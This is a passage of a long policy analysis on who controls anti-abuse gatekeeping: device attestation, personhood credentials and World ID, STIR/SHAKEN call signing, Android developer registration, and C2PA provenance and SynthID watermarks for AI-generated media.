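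Apple has offered a system of this kind, Private Access Tokens, on iPhones and Macs since 2022. Apple checks the device, and another company, such as Cloudflare, issues the token. Apple learns which device asked but not which site the token is for. The issuer does not learn which device asked, and the site learns only that an issuer it trusts has vouched for the visitor. The visitor usually notices nothing and sees no puzzle. A site can still offer an ordinary puzzle to visitors without a token.

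### Web Environment Integrity

In July 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a stronger system for web browsers. A site could use the browser to request a verdict on the visitor's device and software, signed by an attester such as Google Play. The engineers hoped this would help sites detect bots and fake accounts, and help advertisers confirm that people had seen their advertisements.

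Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and several smaller browser makers opposed the proposal. Critics feared that sites would turn away anybody whose browser or operating system the attester had not approved, even if it worked well. Apple's tokens raised the same worry, but Chrome has many more users than Safari, so a site that required Google's verdict would have lost fewer visitors.

The engineers had anticipated this objection and considered withholding the verdict on a small share of visits, to stop sites from relying on it. If the share were 5 per cent, a shop that required a verdict would lose one genuine customer in twenty. But a bot could then pretend to be one of the visitors without a verdict, so the shop would still need another way to check them.

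Google dropped the proposal in November 2023.

### Where phones need approval in 2026

On 22 April 2026 Google announced a new check for suspicious website visitors. The site displays a QR code, and the visitor scans it with a phone. According to Zhen, this involves a human and should make automated fraud unprofitable.

An Android phone passes only if it has a recent version of Google Play Services, background software that normally comes with Google-licensed phones. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) pointed out that phones without it fail by default. These include phones running certain privacy-focused versions of Android and models sold without a Google licence, such as Huawei's recent ones. iPhones need iOS 15 or later, and some of the older supported versions also need a reCAPTCHA app.

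The requirement predates the announcement. PiunikaWeb (2026) found an October 2025 copy of Google's help page that already listed Play Services as necessary. People with unusual phones had even less warning than Gmail gave bulk senders about its rules.

Hashim (2026), in *Google's New reCAPTCHA QR System Locks Out Privacy-Focused Android Users*, sees the check as a revival of Web Environment Integrity. Doctorow (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, similarly objects that companies will be able to block people with independent versions of Android, which many choose to avoid trackers and advertisements.

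At present, though, the check does not have to lock anyone out, because Google lets people switch to a visual or audio puzzle. Google calls the check experimental, and Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* list it as a preview from 24 July.

Bots can switch to a puzzle too. As long as this option remains, the QR code stops only bots that cannot solve puzzles, and hardly any attackers have to use such bots. Google could make the check more effective by removing the puzzle, but this would shut out people without an approved phone and some blind people who rely on the audio version. *Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google is also testing a check that asks visitors to make hand gestures in front of a webcam, with the same alternatives.

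Apps can be stricter than websites. Google's Play Integrity service lets an app check whether it is running on a phone that Google has certified. It replaced SafetyNet, which Google shut down in January 2025. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) describes the result. If a bank's app requires certification, a customer with an independent version of Android cannot solve a puzzle instead, and must use the bank's website or buy another phone.

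Certification is also not the same as security. Volunteers may keep an independent system fully up to date, while a certified phone that has had no security updates for years can still pass the ordinary level of Google's test. The test hinders criminals who run altered apps on modified phones, which is a good reason for a bank to use it. But it treats every unapproved system as suspicious, much as a blocklist of home internet addresses treats every home mail server as a bot.

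Governments may also come to rely on these services. The technical plans for the European Union's age-verification app listed checks by Google's Play Integrity and Apple's equivalent. In *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a participant in the project's public discussion strongly urged the developers to drop the idea. Under such a plan, European adults could prove their age with the app only on a phone that one of two American companies had approved.

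### Personhood credentials

Attestation shows that a device is genuine, but one spammer can own many genuine phones. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a way to count people instead in *Personhood credentials* (2024). A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. The idea relies on the fact that AI systems cannot appear in the physical world as a person or break modern cryptography.

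Their definition has two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the holder's activity is unlinkable, meaning that nobody can trace it from one site to another, even if the issuer and the sites share their records.

Suppose that a government issues credentials to everyone with a tax number, and that Maria wants to join an online forum:

1. Maria proves that the tax number is hers. The government records that somebody has used the number, but not which credential it led to.
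2. Maria's phone creates a private key and a matching public key. The government adds the public key to its list of valid ones.
3. The forum asks for proof. Maria's phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows that the phone holds a private key matching some public key on the list, without revealing which.
4. The phone also combines Maria's secret with the forum's name to compute a code, called a nullifier. Maria always gets the same code on this forum and a different one on every other site.

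If Maria tries to open a second account, the forum receives the same code and can refuse her. It can also ban the code if she breaks the rules. Adler and colleagues add that a person could use a credential to vouch for an AI agent, and that a site could suspend the person if the agent caused harm.

Maria can still hand an account to a chatbot or sell it, but each person can supply only a limited number of accounts. Suppose the forum accepts credentials from three issuers, so that each person can open up to three accounts. A spammer who wanted 10,000 accounts would need credentials from at least 3,334 people. If each credential cost $10 on the black market, the total would be $100,000, compared with $50 for puzzles.

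A ban also does more harm when people cannot open a new account. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people who break a rule by accident could suffer, and consider it particularly important for sites to make their rules easy to find. They say less about what people should do if a site bans them by mistake.

They want several issuers, partly so that people have a choice. With only one, anybody who objected to its methods would have to accept them or go without a credential. But if people could get unlimited credentials, the limit on accounts would be ineffective. They therefore propose a small number of issuers, each limited to one credential per person. The issuers could be governments, companies or non-profits, and they could use identity documents, biometrics or a person's social connections.

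### World ID

The best-known attempt to build such a system is World ID, the credential of a project called World, which was named Worldcoin until October 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project. To enrol, a person looks into the Orb, a device that photographs their irises. Software turns the pictures into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If nothing matches, the person gets a credential on their phone. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such systems, describes the same approach, which uses iris patterns to show that people are unique and zero-knowledge proofs to keep them anonymous.

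Checking each newcomer against everyone already enrolled produces more wrongful rejections as the system grows. Suppose the codes from two different people's eyes match by chance once in ten billion comparisons. With a million holders, the system would wrongly reject about one newcomer in 10,000 as a duplicate, rising to about one in 100 with 100 million holders. More precise scans reduce these errors, but a person who is wrongly rejected cannot enrol with different eyes.

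By spring 2025 World had verified about 12 million people with eye scans, according to the project. That was less than 1 per cent of the number of people who use Gmail, so few general websites could have required World ID without excluding most of their users.

World has since looked for more specialised uses. In September 2026 it released free software for age checks and other private identity proofs (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). In October it launched tools for banks that combine its credentials with a way to verify AI agents and checks that a live person is present (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

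Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects its data. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop in March 2024, and Hong Kong's did the same two months later. In January 2025 Brazil stopped it from paying people for their scans, because the money might influence their consent. In May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. Adler and colleagues note that some governments later lifted their restrictions, and that ties to a cryptocurrency, such as World's, can complicate the financial relationship between an issuer and its users.

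Limiting each person to one credential is hard to reconcile with privacy law. European law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted in many cases, but if an issuer deletes every trace of a person's iris code, that person can enrol again and get a second credential. An issuer that checks tax numbers has the same problem, although a list of used numbers is less sensitive than a database of iris codes.

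### Will sites accept more than a few issuers?

The table compares who has power in each design.

| Design | Who may issue | Who decides which issuers count | What a refused person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's QR check | Google | Google, for sites that choose its service | Solve a visual or audio puzzle, while Google still offers them |
| Play Integrity | Google | The app's developer, who can choose not to use it | Use a certified phone, or a website if there is one |
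| Private Access Tokens | Issuers that Apple accepts | Apple and each site | Solve a puzzle, if the site offers one |
| Personhood credentials | Any organisation that people trust | Each site | Apply to another issuer that the site accepts |
| World ID | World | Each site | Use another method, if the site offers one |

In theory, personhood credentials could prevent the kind of concentration that happened in email. Gmail judges senders well because it sees so much mail. A credential from a small issuer, however, is mathematically as good as one from a large issuer, and issuers do not see where people use their credentials, so they cannot collect the data that would give them an advantage. Even a small website, such as a forum with fifty members, could limit each person to one account without buying a score from a company that watches millions of sites.

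A site has good reasons to accept only a few issuers. Each extra issuer may let every person open another account, and a careless or dishonest one could sell thousands of credentials to a single spammer. The site therefore has to judge every issuer on its list. Email receivers faced the same problem with ARC, and most of those that used it kept a fixed list of trusted forwarders. Adler and colleagues accept that sites will have to choose which issuers to trust, and that these choices could concentrate power in a few of them.

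Privacy is also a reason to have few token issuers. A site can see which issuer signed a token, so a token from an issuer with a million customers reveals very little, while one from an issuer with 40 customers nearly identifies the visitor. The engineers who designed Privacy Pass acknowledged that limiting the number of issuers protects privacy but leads to centralization.

Website certificates, the signed files that let a browser confirm it has reached the right site, are a useful precedent for personhood credentials. Dozens of organisations issue them, and the non-profit Let's Encrypt does so for free. But a few browser makers decide which issuers to trust, and their browsers show a warning when a site's certificate comes from anyone else. The system works well for most people, partly because browser makers publish their rules and usually explain publicly why they remove an issuer. There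 are no comparable agreed rules for personhood credentials.

Most sites will probably accept only a few issuers, unless governments issue the credentials. Adler and colleagues suggest that sites could safely accept many issuers if few people were eligible for more than one. A site could take credentials from all 27 EU countries, for example, and most people would still get only one account. This would avoid a single global issuer, but most people would depend on one government for their credential. According to Adler and colleagues, about 850 million people have no official identity document, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Both groups may be better off if sites use puzzles instead, even though bots can solve them.

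## Defences against scam calls and scam apps

Each website chooses which proofs to accept from a visitor, but for phone calls in the United States and apps on Android phones, the government or a company now makes that choice for everyone. Congress ordered telephone carriers to sign calls, and a regulator can cut off carriers that break the rules. Google has begun to block the ordinary installation of Android apps whose developers have not registered their identity with the company.

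### How carriers sign calls

A caller can display a false number about as easily as a spammer can put a false address in the From line. This is called spoofing. It has honest uses, such as a business showing its main number on calls from its other lines, but scammers use it to pose as a bank or a government office.

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards that lets a carrier vouch for the number, much as a domain vouches for a message with DKIM. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telephone regulator, sets out how it works in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a long list of proposals to improve it. Suppose that Ann calls Ben:

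1. Ann's carrier considers what it knows about Ann and her right to use the number, and chooses a level of assurance: A, B or C.
2. It writes a short statement containing the number and the level, signs it with a private key, and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
3. Any carriers in between pass the statement on.
4. Ben's carrier fetches the matching public key, checks the signature, and compares the signed number with the one that the call displays.
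5. It can then use the result to help decide whether to connect, label or block the call.

The main part of the statement looks roughly like this:

`{"attest":"A", "orig":{"tn":"12025550143"}, "dest":{"tn":["12025550178"]}, "iat":1790000000}`

The fields give the level, Ann's number, Ben's number and the time of the call. The levels have fixed meanings:

| Level | What the carrier asserts | Example |
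|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer and has verified that the customer may use the number | A dentist calls from a number that the carrier assigned |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer but has not verified the number | A call centre displays a number it got from another carrier |
| C (gateway) | It is passing on a call from someone it does not know | A call arrives from a foreign network |

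The levels describe only the caller's identity and number, so a fraudster who rents a number in the ordinary way can correctly receive an A.

### Who may sign

Anyone with a domain can publish a DKIM key, but a carrier needs permission to sign calls. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, sets the conditions. The company iconectiv applies them and gives each approved carrier a token. The carrier presents the token to one of 11 certification authorities, which issues the certificate used to sign calls. Certificates expire, so a carrier that loses its token eventually loses the ability to sign. According to the governance authority's report on 2025 (STI-GA, 2026), more than 1,900 carriers take part, making this by far the largest such system in the world.

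To get a token, a carrier must file a revenue form with the FCC, obtain a company code, and be listed in the Robocall Mitigation Database. Carriers use this database to tell the FCC whether they sign calls and how they keep illegal calls off their networks. In April 2026 it contained filings from 10,872 carriers, far more than the number that sign. Some carriers that don't sign are exempt, such as resellers that don't control network equipment.

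The database is also the FCC's main way of barring a carrier. American carriers may accept calls only from carriers with a filing in it, so removing a carrier's filing cuts it off from the country's phone network. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 carriers that had not corrected deficient filings.

This is far stronger than the blocklists of the 1990s because carriers must comply with it. But the FCC must follow legal procedures, and a carrier can challenge its decisions in court.

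### Extra time for small carriers

The TRACED Act of 2019 required carriers to sign calls on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. It also let the FCC extend this deadline for carriers that would suffer undue hardship. The FCC must reconsider these extensions every year and publish its reasons. The latest review, *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025), recounts how the FCC treated small carriers.

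The FCC first gave carriers with 100,000 lines or fewer a two-year extension. It later cut this to one year for small carriers that rely on other companies' connections to reach their customers, because it found that these carriers were likely to be a source of illegal robocalls. Two carriers applied for individual extensions, and the FCC refused both.

The industry's own rules also caused a problem by initially limiting tokens to carriers with direct access to phone numbers from the national administrators, which excluded carriers that got their numbers from other companies. The Governance Authority dropped this condition in May 2021, weeks before the deadline. The FCC had already excused carriers that could not get a token, so the condition did not put them in breach of the law.

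By the 2025 review, only 105 filings, 1.13 per cent of the database, still claimed the exception for carriers that cannot get a token. Many did not fully explain why the carrier could not get one, and nobody wrote to the FCC to defend the exception. Getting permission to sign therefore no longer seems to be a big obstacle for small carriers, though they still have to pay fees and keep their filings up to date. They may hire another company to do the signing, but they must hold their own certificate and choose the attestation level for each call themselves.

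### Why so many scam calls carry a good signature

Signatures travel only over internet-based networks, and older equipment along the way drops them. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, 41.7 per cent of calls still had a signature when they reached the recipient's carrier: 30.1 per cent at level A, 3.3 per cent at B and 8.3 per cent at C. TransNexus, which sells software to carriers, suspects that some carriers deliberately send calls over old equipment to hide who signed them. The share of calls arriving with a signature rose to 42.3 per cent in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026) and 54.8 per cent in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

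Smaller carriers account for most of the gap. TNS (2025), another company that analyses calls, found signatures on 84 per cent of the traffic between seven of the largest carriers in the first half of 2025, but on only 21 per cent of calls involving smaller carriers.

Americans received an average of 14.2 robocalls a month in early 2025, nearly four years after the deadline, according to a count by the call-blocking company YouMail that the FCC (2025) cites. That figure includes lawful calls, such as appointment reminders. The FCC received 906,622 robocall complaints from 2020 to 2024, which In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease, though people may also have stopped bothering to complain.

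The bigger disappointment is that carriers sign so many bad calls at the highest level. The 2026 proposals quote figures from TNS and from Numeracle, a company that helps businesses identify themselves to the people they call:

| Calls | Source | Share signed at level A |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal calls | Numeracle | 48% |
| Robocalls from the carriers that sign the most robocalls | Numeracle | 93.4% |
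| Calls from invalid numbers, largest carriers, first half of 2025 | TNS | About 8% |
| Calls from invalid numbers, other carriers, first half of 2025 | TNS | 57% |

If 48 per cent of illegal calls have an A-level attestation and only about 30 per cent of all calls do, an A makes a call slightly more suspicious. The two figures come from different samples, so the comparison is rough, but a receiving carrier can't treat an A as a sign that a call is legitimate.

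Some of these signatures are correct, because a scammer can call from a number they are entitled to use. That cannot explain the signatures on calls from invalid numbers, or many of those in an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of the calls in the analysis had an A or a B. An A on any of them is false. A B might be accurate, but it means that the carrier knew which customer was placing the call.

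The carrier that signs a call also earns money from it, and usually earns more by carrying more calls. The carriers responsible for illegal calls seem to be few and easy to find. In a sample analysed by the conference-call company ZipDX, 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls, and 45 for 90 per cent. The standards' designers expected carriers to build up reputations from the calls they signed, as domains do at Gmail. But other carriers kept accepting calls from SK Teleco after investigators had repeatedly traced scam calls back to it.

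The Governance Authority has been lenient too. It told FCC staff that it had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative, except when a carrier failed to pay its fees or supply the revenue data used to calculate them. It has also revoked tokens after FCC enforcement. As far as the FCC knows, it has never suspended or removed a certification authority.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed to make carriers vet one another. Before accepting calls from another carrier, a company would have to collect details of that carrier's owners, copies of its managers' identity documents, its real business address and details of any investigations in the past five years. The Governance Authority would have to make similar checks before issuing a token. Carriers would also have to refuse unsigned calls that reach them over internet connections.

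These measures would probably catch some of the worst carriers, but they could also create new gatekeepers. The FCC expects outside firms to do much of the vetting and to become "information clearinghouses" that hold records on many carriers. It asks whether it should make everyone use a particular clearinghouse, and how to deal with carriers that use the vetting to harm competitors. If one carrier refuses another by mistake, the FCC thinks the two can settle it themselves, though it invites other views. That is optimistic, because a small carrier may depend on the company that has refused it.

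### Cloned voices

In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary election. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, signed 3,978 of them at level A although the number was spoofed. It later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which already banned most calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient had consented. The ruling gives regulators and recipients a clear basis for acting against a caller even when fraud is hard to prove. It is much less useful against criminals abroad or callers nobody can identify, and it doesn't help a carrier recognise a cloned voice.

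Call signing doesn't stop voice cloning either. If someone copies a woman's voice from a video and calls her father from a newly rented number to ask for bail money, the carrier can correctly sign the call at level A. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were impersonating senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Such scams are hard to count because victims often can't tell a cloned voice from a good impression, and many never report the call.

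The father's best defence is probably to hang up and ring his daughter on the number he already has. This works like Graham's list of known email addresses, and it doesn't depend on any carrier. But it only helps people who think of it while someone they love seems to be in trouble.

### Registering Android developers

Android has always let people install apps from outside Google's Play Store, which is known as sideloading. Scammers exploit this by persuading people, often over the phone, to install a harmful app. In March 2026, *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026), by Google's head of Android app safety, reported that a company analysis had found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play.

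Android developers sign their apps, which lets a phone check that an update comes from the same developer as the original. They could do this anonymously, so a criminal whose app Google had blocked could return with a new key. To prevent this, Google announced in August 2025 that it would attach a verified identity to each app. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* compares this with an ID check at an airport, which is separate from the bag search. Verification does not include a review of the app itself.

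Developers pay $25, supply a government identity document and register their apps. Organisations also need a nine-digit business number from Dun & Bradstreet, which is free but can take up to 28 days to arrive. When someone installs an app on a phone that Google has certified, the phone checks whether a verified developer has registered it. F-Droid, an independent app store, says that more than 95 per cent of Android devices outside China are certified, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

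The fee will not deter criminals, but the identity check might. A gang that got $1,000 from each of 20 victims before Google blocked its app could easily pay someone several thousand dollars to register the next app in that person's name. Google's rule should therefore stop careless or poor scammers first, and its effect on the others depends on how quickly Google connects a new account to a gang it has already blocked.

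Google opened registration to all developers in March 2026. The requirement took effect on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but only for seven app stores. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) lists these as Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. Google had stated on its help page that the rule would cover every app installed on certified phones in those countries from September. The global rollout begins in January 2027 with the same seven stores and reaches all other sources over several months, according to Pogorelec's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026).

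Google first applied the rule to stores run mostly by big companies, although it had justified the rule by citing malware from outside its own store. Until the rule also covers sideloaded apps, nobody can tell how well it works against the scams it was meant to stop.

### Independent stores and Google's concessions

*F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) describes F-Droid as the most popular store for free and open-source Android apps. F-Droid is one of the rule's strongest critics, and the campaign website Keep Android Open quotes it as calling the rule an "existential threat". Many open-source apps come from volunteers who have never dealt with Google, and some of them may have stopped maintaining their apps. If they don't register, F-Droid's users will have trouble installing those apps, whatever F-Droid does.

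Critics also object to the registration terms. Keep Android Open says that developers must, among other things, accept Google's terms and conditions, provide evidence of their signing key, and list all their current and future apps. Registration also gives Google a list that links apps to real people. Google says that it will handle governments' requests for this list under its existing legal process, but that may not reassure developers of apps for protesters in countries that jail protesters.

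Google has made several concessions:

- **Limited accounts.** Students and hobbyists can share apps without a fee or an identity document. The limit was 20 devices, and Google has raised it to 50.
- **An "advanced flow".** Phone owners can choose to allow apps from unverified developers.
- **Installation by cable.** Developers can still install any app from a computer with a tool called Android Debug Bridge.
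- **Help for open-source stores.** Google has published a separate guide to registering the apps they distribute.

The advanced flow is deliberately slow. According to *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026), the owner finds and turns on a setting in the developer options, unlocks the phone again, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. The owner can then allow unverified apps for seven days or indefinitely.

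The one-day wait is a sensible defence against phone scams, which usually depend on keeping the victim on the line and in a hurry. It gives a frightened person time to ask a relative or call the bank. It also puts off people who only want to try a small weather app, and independent stores will lose some of them. Keep Android Open's claim that the rule allows "no opt-out" is wrong for phone owners but closer to the truth for developers, because those who refuse to register can reach only people who have completed all these steps.

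The limited accounts help less than they seem to, because they only cover 50 devices. A teacher can share an app freely with a class of 30, but has to pay and provide identification to share it with a whole school. An anonymous developer whose app becomes popular has to do the same or stop at 50 devices.

Google says that registered apps account for over 99 per cent of Android installations. A few popular apps make up a large part of that total, so thousands of small apps could be unregistered without changing the figure much. The number of unregistered apps would be a better measure of the harm to small developers.

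### A regulator's rules and a company's

| | Signed calls | Registered Android developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | Congress and the FCC, with an industry body for tokens | Google |
| Who can object beforehand | Anyone can file public comments with the FCC | Developers can send feedback, which Google may ignore |
| Appeal | A carrier that loses its token can appeal to the FCC | Google's help page describes no appeal |
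| Cost to small operators | Fees, filings and a certificate, after one or two extra years | $25 and an identity document, or nothing for up to 50 devices |
| Can the recipient overrule a block? | No | Yes, after a day's wait |

Developers pay much less to comply than carriers do. But the rule stops anyone who lacks an accepted identity document, or who needs to stay anonymous, from reaching more than 50 devices.

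Carriers have better formal rights than app developers, but they have hardly used them. By May 2026 no carrier had appealed to the FCC against losing its token, probably because the Governance Authority revoked so few and restored carriers that fixed the problem. The FCC has proposed extending the right of appeal to carriers that are refused a token. A developer whom Google wrongly rejects or bans depends much more on Google's goodwill.

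Phone owners have more choice over apps than over calls. They can still install an app from an unregistered developer they trust, but they cannot choose to receive calls from a carrier that the FCC has removed from its database.

Public rule-making is also slow. Even if the FCC adopts its 2026 proposals, carriers will have at least a year before the vetting rules apply, and another six months to check the companies they already deal with. Google began enforcing its rule in four countries about 13 months after announcing it.

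But the FCC's slow procedure also produced most of the evidence that call signing works badly. The law makes the FCC review its exemptions every year and report to Congress, and its requests for comments prompted banks, consumer groups and rival companies to submit their own figures. Google has no such duty, so if registration doesn't reduce scams, outsiders will find that much harder to prove.

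## Labels for AI-generated images, audio and video

Call signing can authenticate a phone number, but not the voice on the call. Two other techniques are meant to label the recording or picture itself. Provenance data is signed information, attached to a file, about how the file was made and edited. A watermark is a signal that an AI generator hides in its output. Checking provenance data requires a list of approved signers, and checking a watermark requires its detector, so whoever controls the list or the detector could become a new gatekeeper.

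### Signed provenance data

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition has hundreds of members, including Sony, Nikon, the Associated Press, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Labels that follow the standard are known publicly as Content Credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes their basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. In October 2023, Leica sold the first consumer camera that writes manifests. Adobe's editing programs and some AI image generators also add them.

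Suppose that Leila, a freelance photographer, takes a picture of a flooded street with such a camera:

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture, as DKIM does for the text of a message.
2. It writes a manifest that contains the hash, the camera's model and the time.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and attaches a certificate, in which a certification authority vouches for that key.
4. When a newspaper's picture editor opens the file, a viewing program recomputes the hash and checks the signature. It also checks that the certificate traces back to an authority on C2PA's trust list.

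If Leila crops the picture in Photoshop, the program adds a second signed manifest that records the edit.

A valid signature does not show that the picture is true. If someone photographs a fake displayed on a good screen, the camera will correctly sign the result as a photograph. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security study of the standard, notes that the standard's designers never meant it to determine authenticity, and that some advocates have overstated what it does.

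The study also found that the hash leaves out a section of the file, called the exclusion range, so someone can change the data there without invalidating the signature. The study argues that a viewer should be able to detect a change to any part of the file, including metadata that C2PA did not write.

### Hidden watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive the removal of data attached to the file. A simplified example shows how a detector can find a signal that nobody can see. A generator uses a secret key to divide an image's million pixels at random into two equal groups. It makes one group a step brighter and the other a step darker, on a scale of 256 steps. The average brightness of the two groups then differs by about 2 steps, compared with about 0.1 of a step in a typical unmarked picture.

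Someone without the key does not know which pixels to compare. If someone crops away three quarters of the picture, the difference is still about ten times what chance would produce, provided the detector can work out which part remains.

Google DeepMind's SynthID uses trained AI models instead of a fixed pattern. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), its detector should still find the mark after cropping, compression, filtering or a screenshot. Google said in October 2026 that more than 180 billion pieces of content carried the mark (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026).

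The best published figure for the accuracy of Google's image watermark comes from the company's own researchers. In October 2025 they reported that a version for outside partners detected 99.72 per cent of marked images under the worst alterations they tried, while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of unmarked ones. The next best method detected 83.37 per cent. Google says people make a million checks a day. If half of those files were unmarked, a 0.1 per cent error rate would mean about 500 false alarms a day.

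On 6 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to anyone who signs in. The detector recognises only media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that the detector will cover Apple's models "soon". If the detector finds nothing, the file may be genuine, may come from another company's model, or may have lost its mark through heavy editing.

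### From the camera to the feed

The table tracks Leila's photograph and two fake pictures of the same flood. A commercial generator made the first fake and added both kinds of label. Somebody made the second on a home computer with an open model, which anyone can download and run, and switched off any labelling.

| Stage | Leila's photograph | Fake from the commercial generator | Fake from the open model |
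|---|---|---|---|
| New file | Valid signature from a camera | Signature and watermark both show AI | No label |
| Edited in a program that supports C2PA | The edit joins the record | The edit joins the record, and the watermark usually survives | At most a record of the edit |
| Screenshot, or upload to a site that drops the data | No label | The watermark usually survives | No label |
| What a viewer can find out | Nothing | AI made it, if the viewer tries the right detector | Nothing |

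A genuine photograph and an unmarked fake end up looking alike to anyone who checks them for labels. The labels work best against people who use a large company's generator and do not try to hide it.

One remedy is to put a watermark in Leila's photograph too. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that a watermark can contain a pointer to the Content Credentials, so that a viewer can recover them after a site has stripped them. This works only if someone stores the credentials and keeps them available. The same work warns that a forger can paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture, which may fool people who never click on the logo.

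### What platforms do with the labels

Social media platforms often fail to label AI-generated content even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 per cent of the posts, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025, which covered 516 posts.

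The generators were partly to blame. Meta's AI tool did not seem to add Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. In earlier testing, Indicator also found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it was enough to remove the data that many platforms look for.

Labels can also be wrong about real photographs. Photoshop attaches Content Credentials automatically, which used to lead Meta to tag pictures as "Made by AI" when photographers had only edited them. The Verge reports that Meta changed the wording to "AI Info" after photographers complained. These mistakes matter more now that platforms have begun to limit the reach of AI content. Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed in August 2026, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*.

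### Who admits the signers and who holds the detectors

C2PA signers need a certificate from an approved authority, as telephone carriers do. Until the end of 2025, a company could buy a certificate from any authority and ask C2PA to add it to an interim list, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate* explains. Since 2026, the signing product must pass C2PA's conformance programme before it can get a certificate that viewers will recognise.

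DigiCert (2026), a certificate authority, compares this to product certification. The maker of a signing program can start with free open-source tools, but must then pass a technical and security evaluation and complete legal paperwork. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, the rival authority SSL.com acknowledges that each new layer of checks adds cost and asks who gets left out. It offers free certificates in response, though applicants must still pass the evaluation.

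The evaluation may be less demanding than it sounds. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that the first phase let participants declare their own compliance, because audits were complicated and C2PA wanted to start quickly. Self-declaration made it easier for small firms to join but made the list weaker evidence of good security. Approved equipment can also fail. SoftwareSeni's *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* (2026) cites a September 2025 incident involving the signing system of Nikon's Z6 III camera.

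Watermarks give power to the company that runs the detector. Google bans automated bulk checks on its public site and limits daily use, with good reason. A forger with unlimited access could alter a fake slightly, test it and repeat until the watermark disappeared, much as spammers send test messages to Gmail. But the limits hamper a newsroom that needs to check 5,000 pictures after an earthquake. Google has been developing a tool for larger users, and InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) lists Shutterstock, Snap, Fox Sports and Canva among the companies that received it early.

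A person who does not know which generator made an image may have to try several detectors. In August 2026 Indicator found detectors for only six of the thirteen companies it checked.

### Labelling laws in Europe and California

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the resulting audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect them. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them to the audience. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July, gave providers of existing generators until 2 December to add the marks. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* (2026) explains that the Omnibus made no other extension to Article 50. The marking duty now covers old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

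California's AI Transparency Act does not cover text, but it also places duties on platforms and on the makers of cameras and recorders:

| Date | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | New generators must mark their output, and publishers must disclose deepfakes | Generators with over a million monthly users must embed a hidden label, offer a visible one and provide a free detector |
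| 2 December 2026 | Older generators must mark their output too | |
| 1 January 2027 | | Large platforms must detect and display provenance data, and must not knowingly strip it. Sites that offer AI models must not knowingly offer ones that fail to add the hidden label |
| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the EU's code must make their detectors work together | |
| 1 January 2028 | | New cameras and recorders must let users include provenance data, by default |

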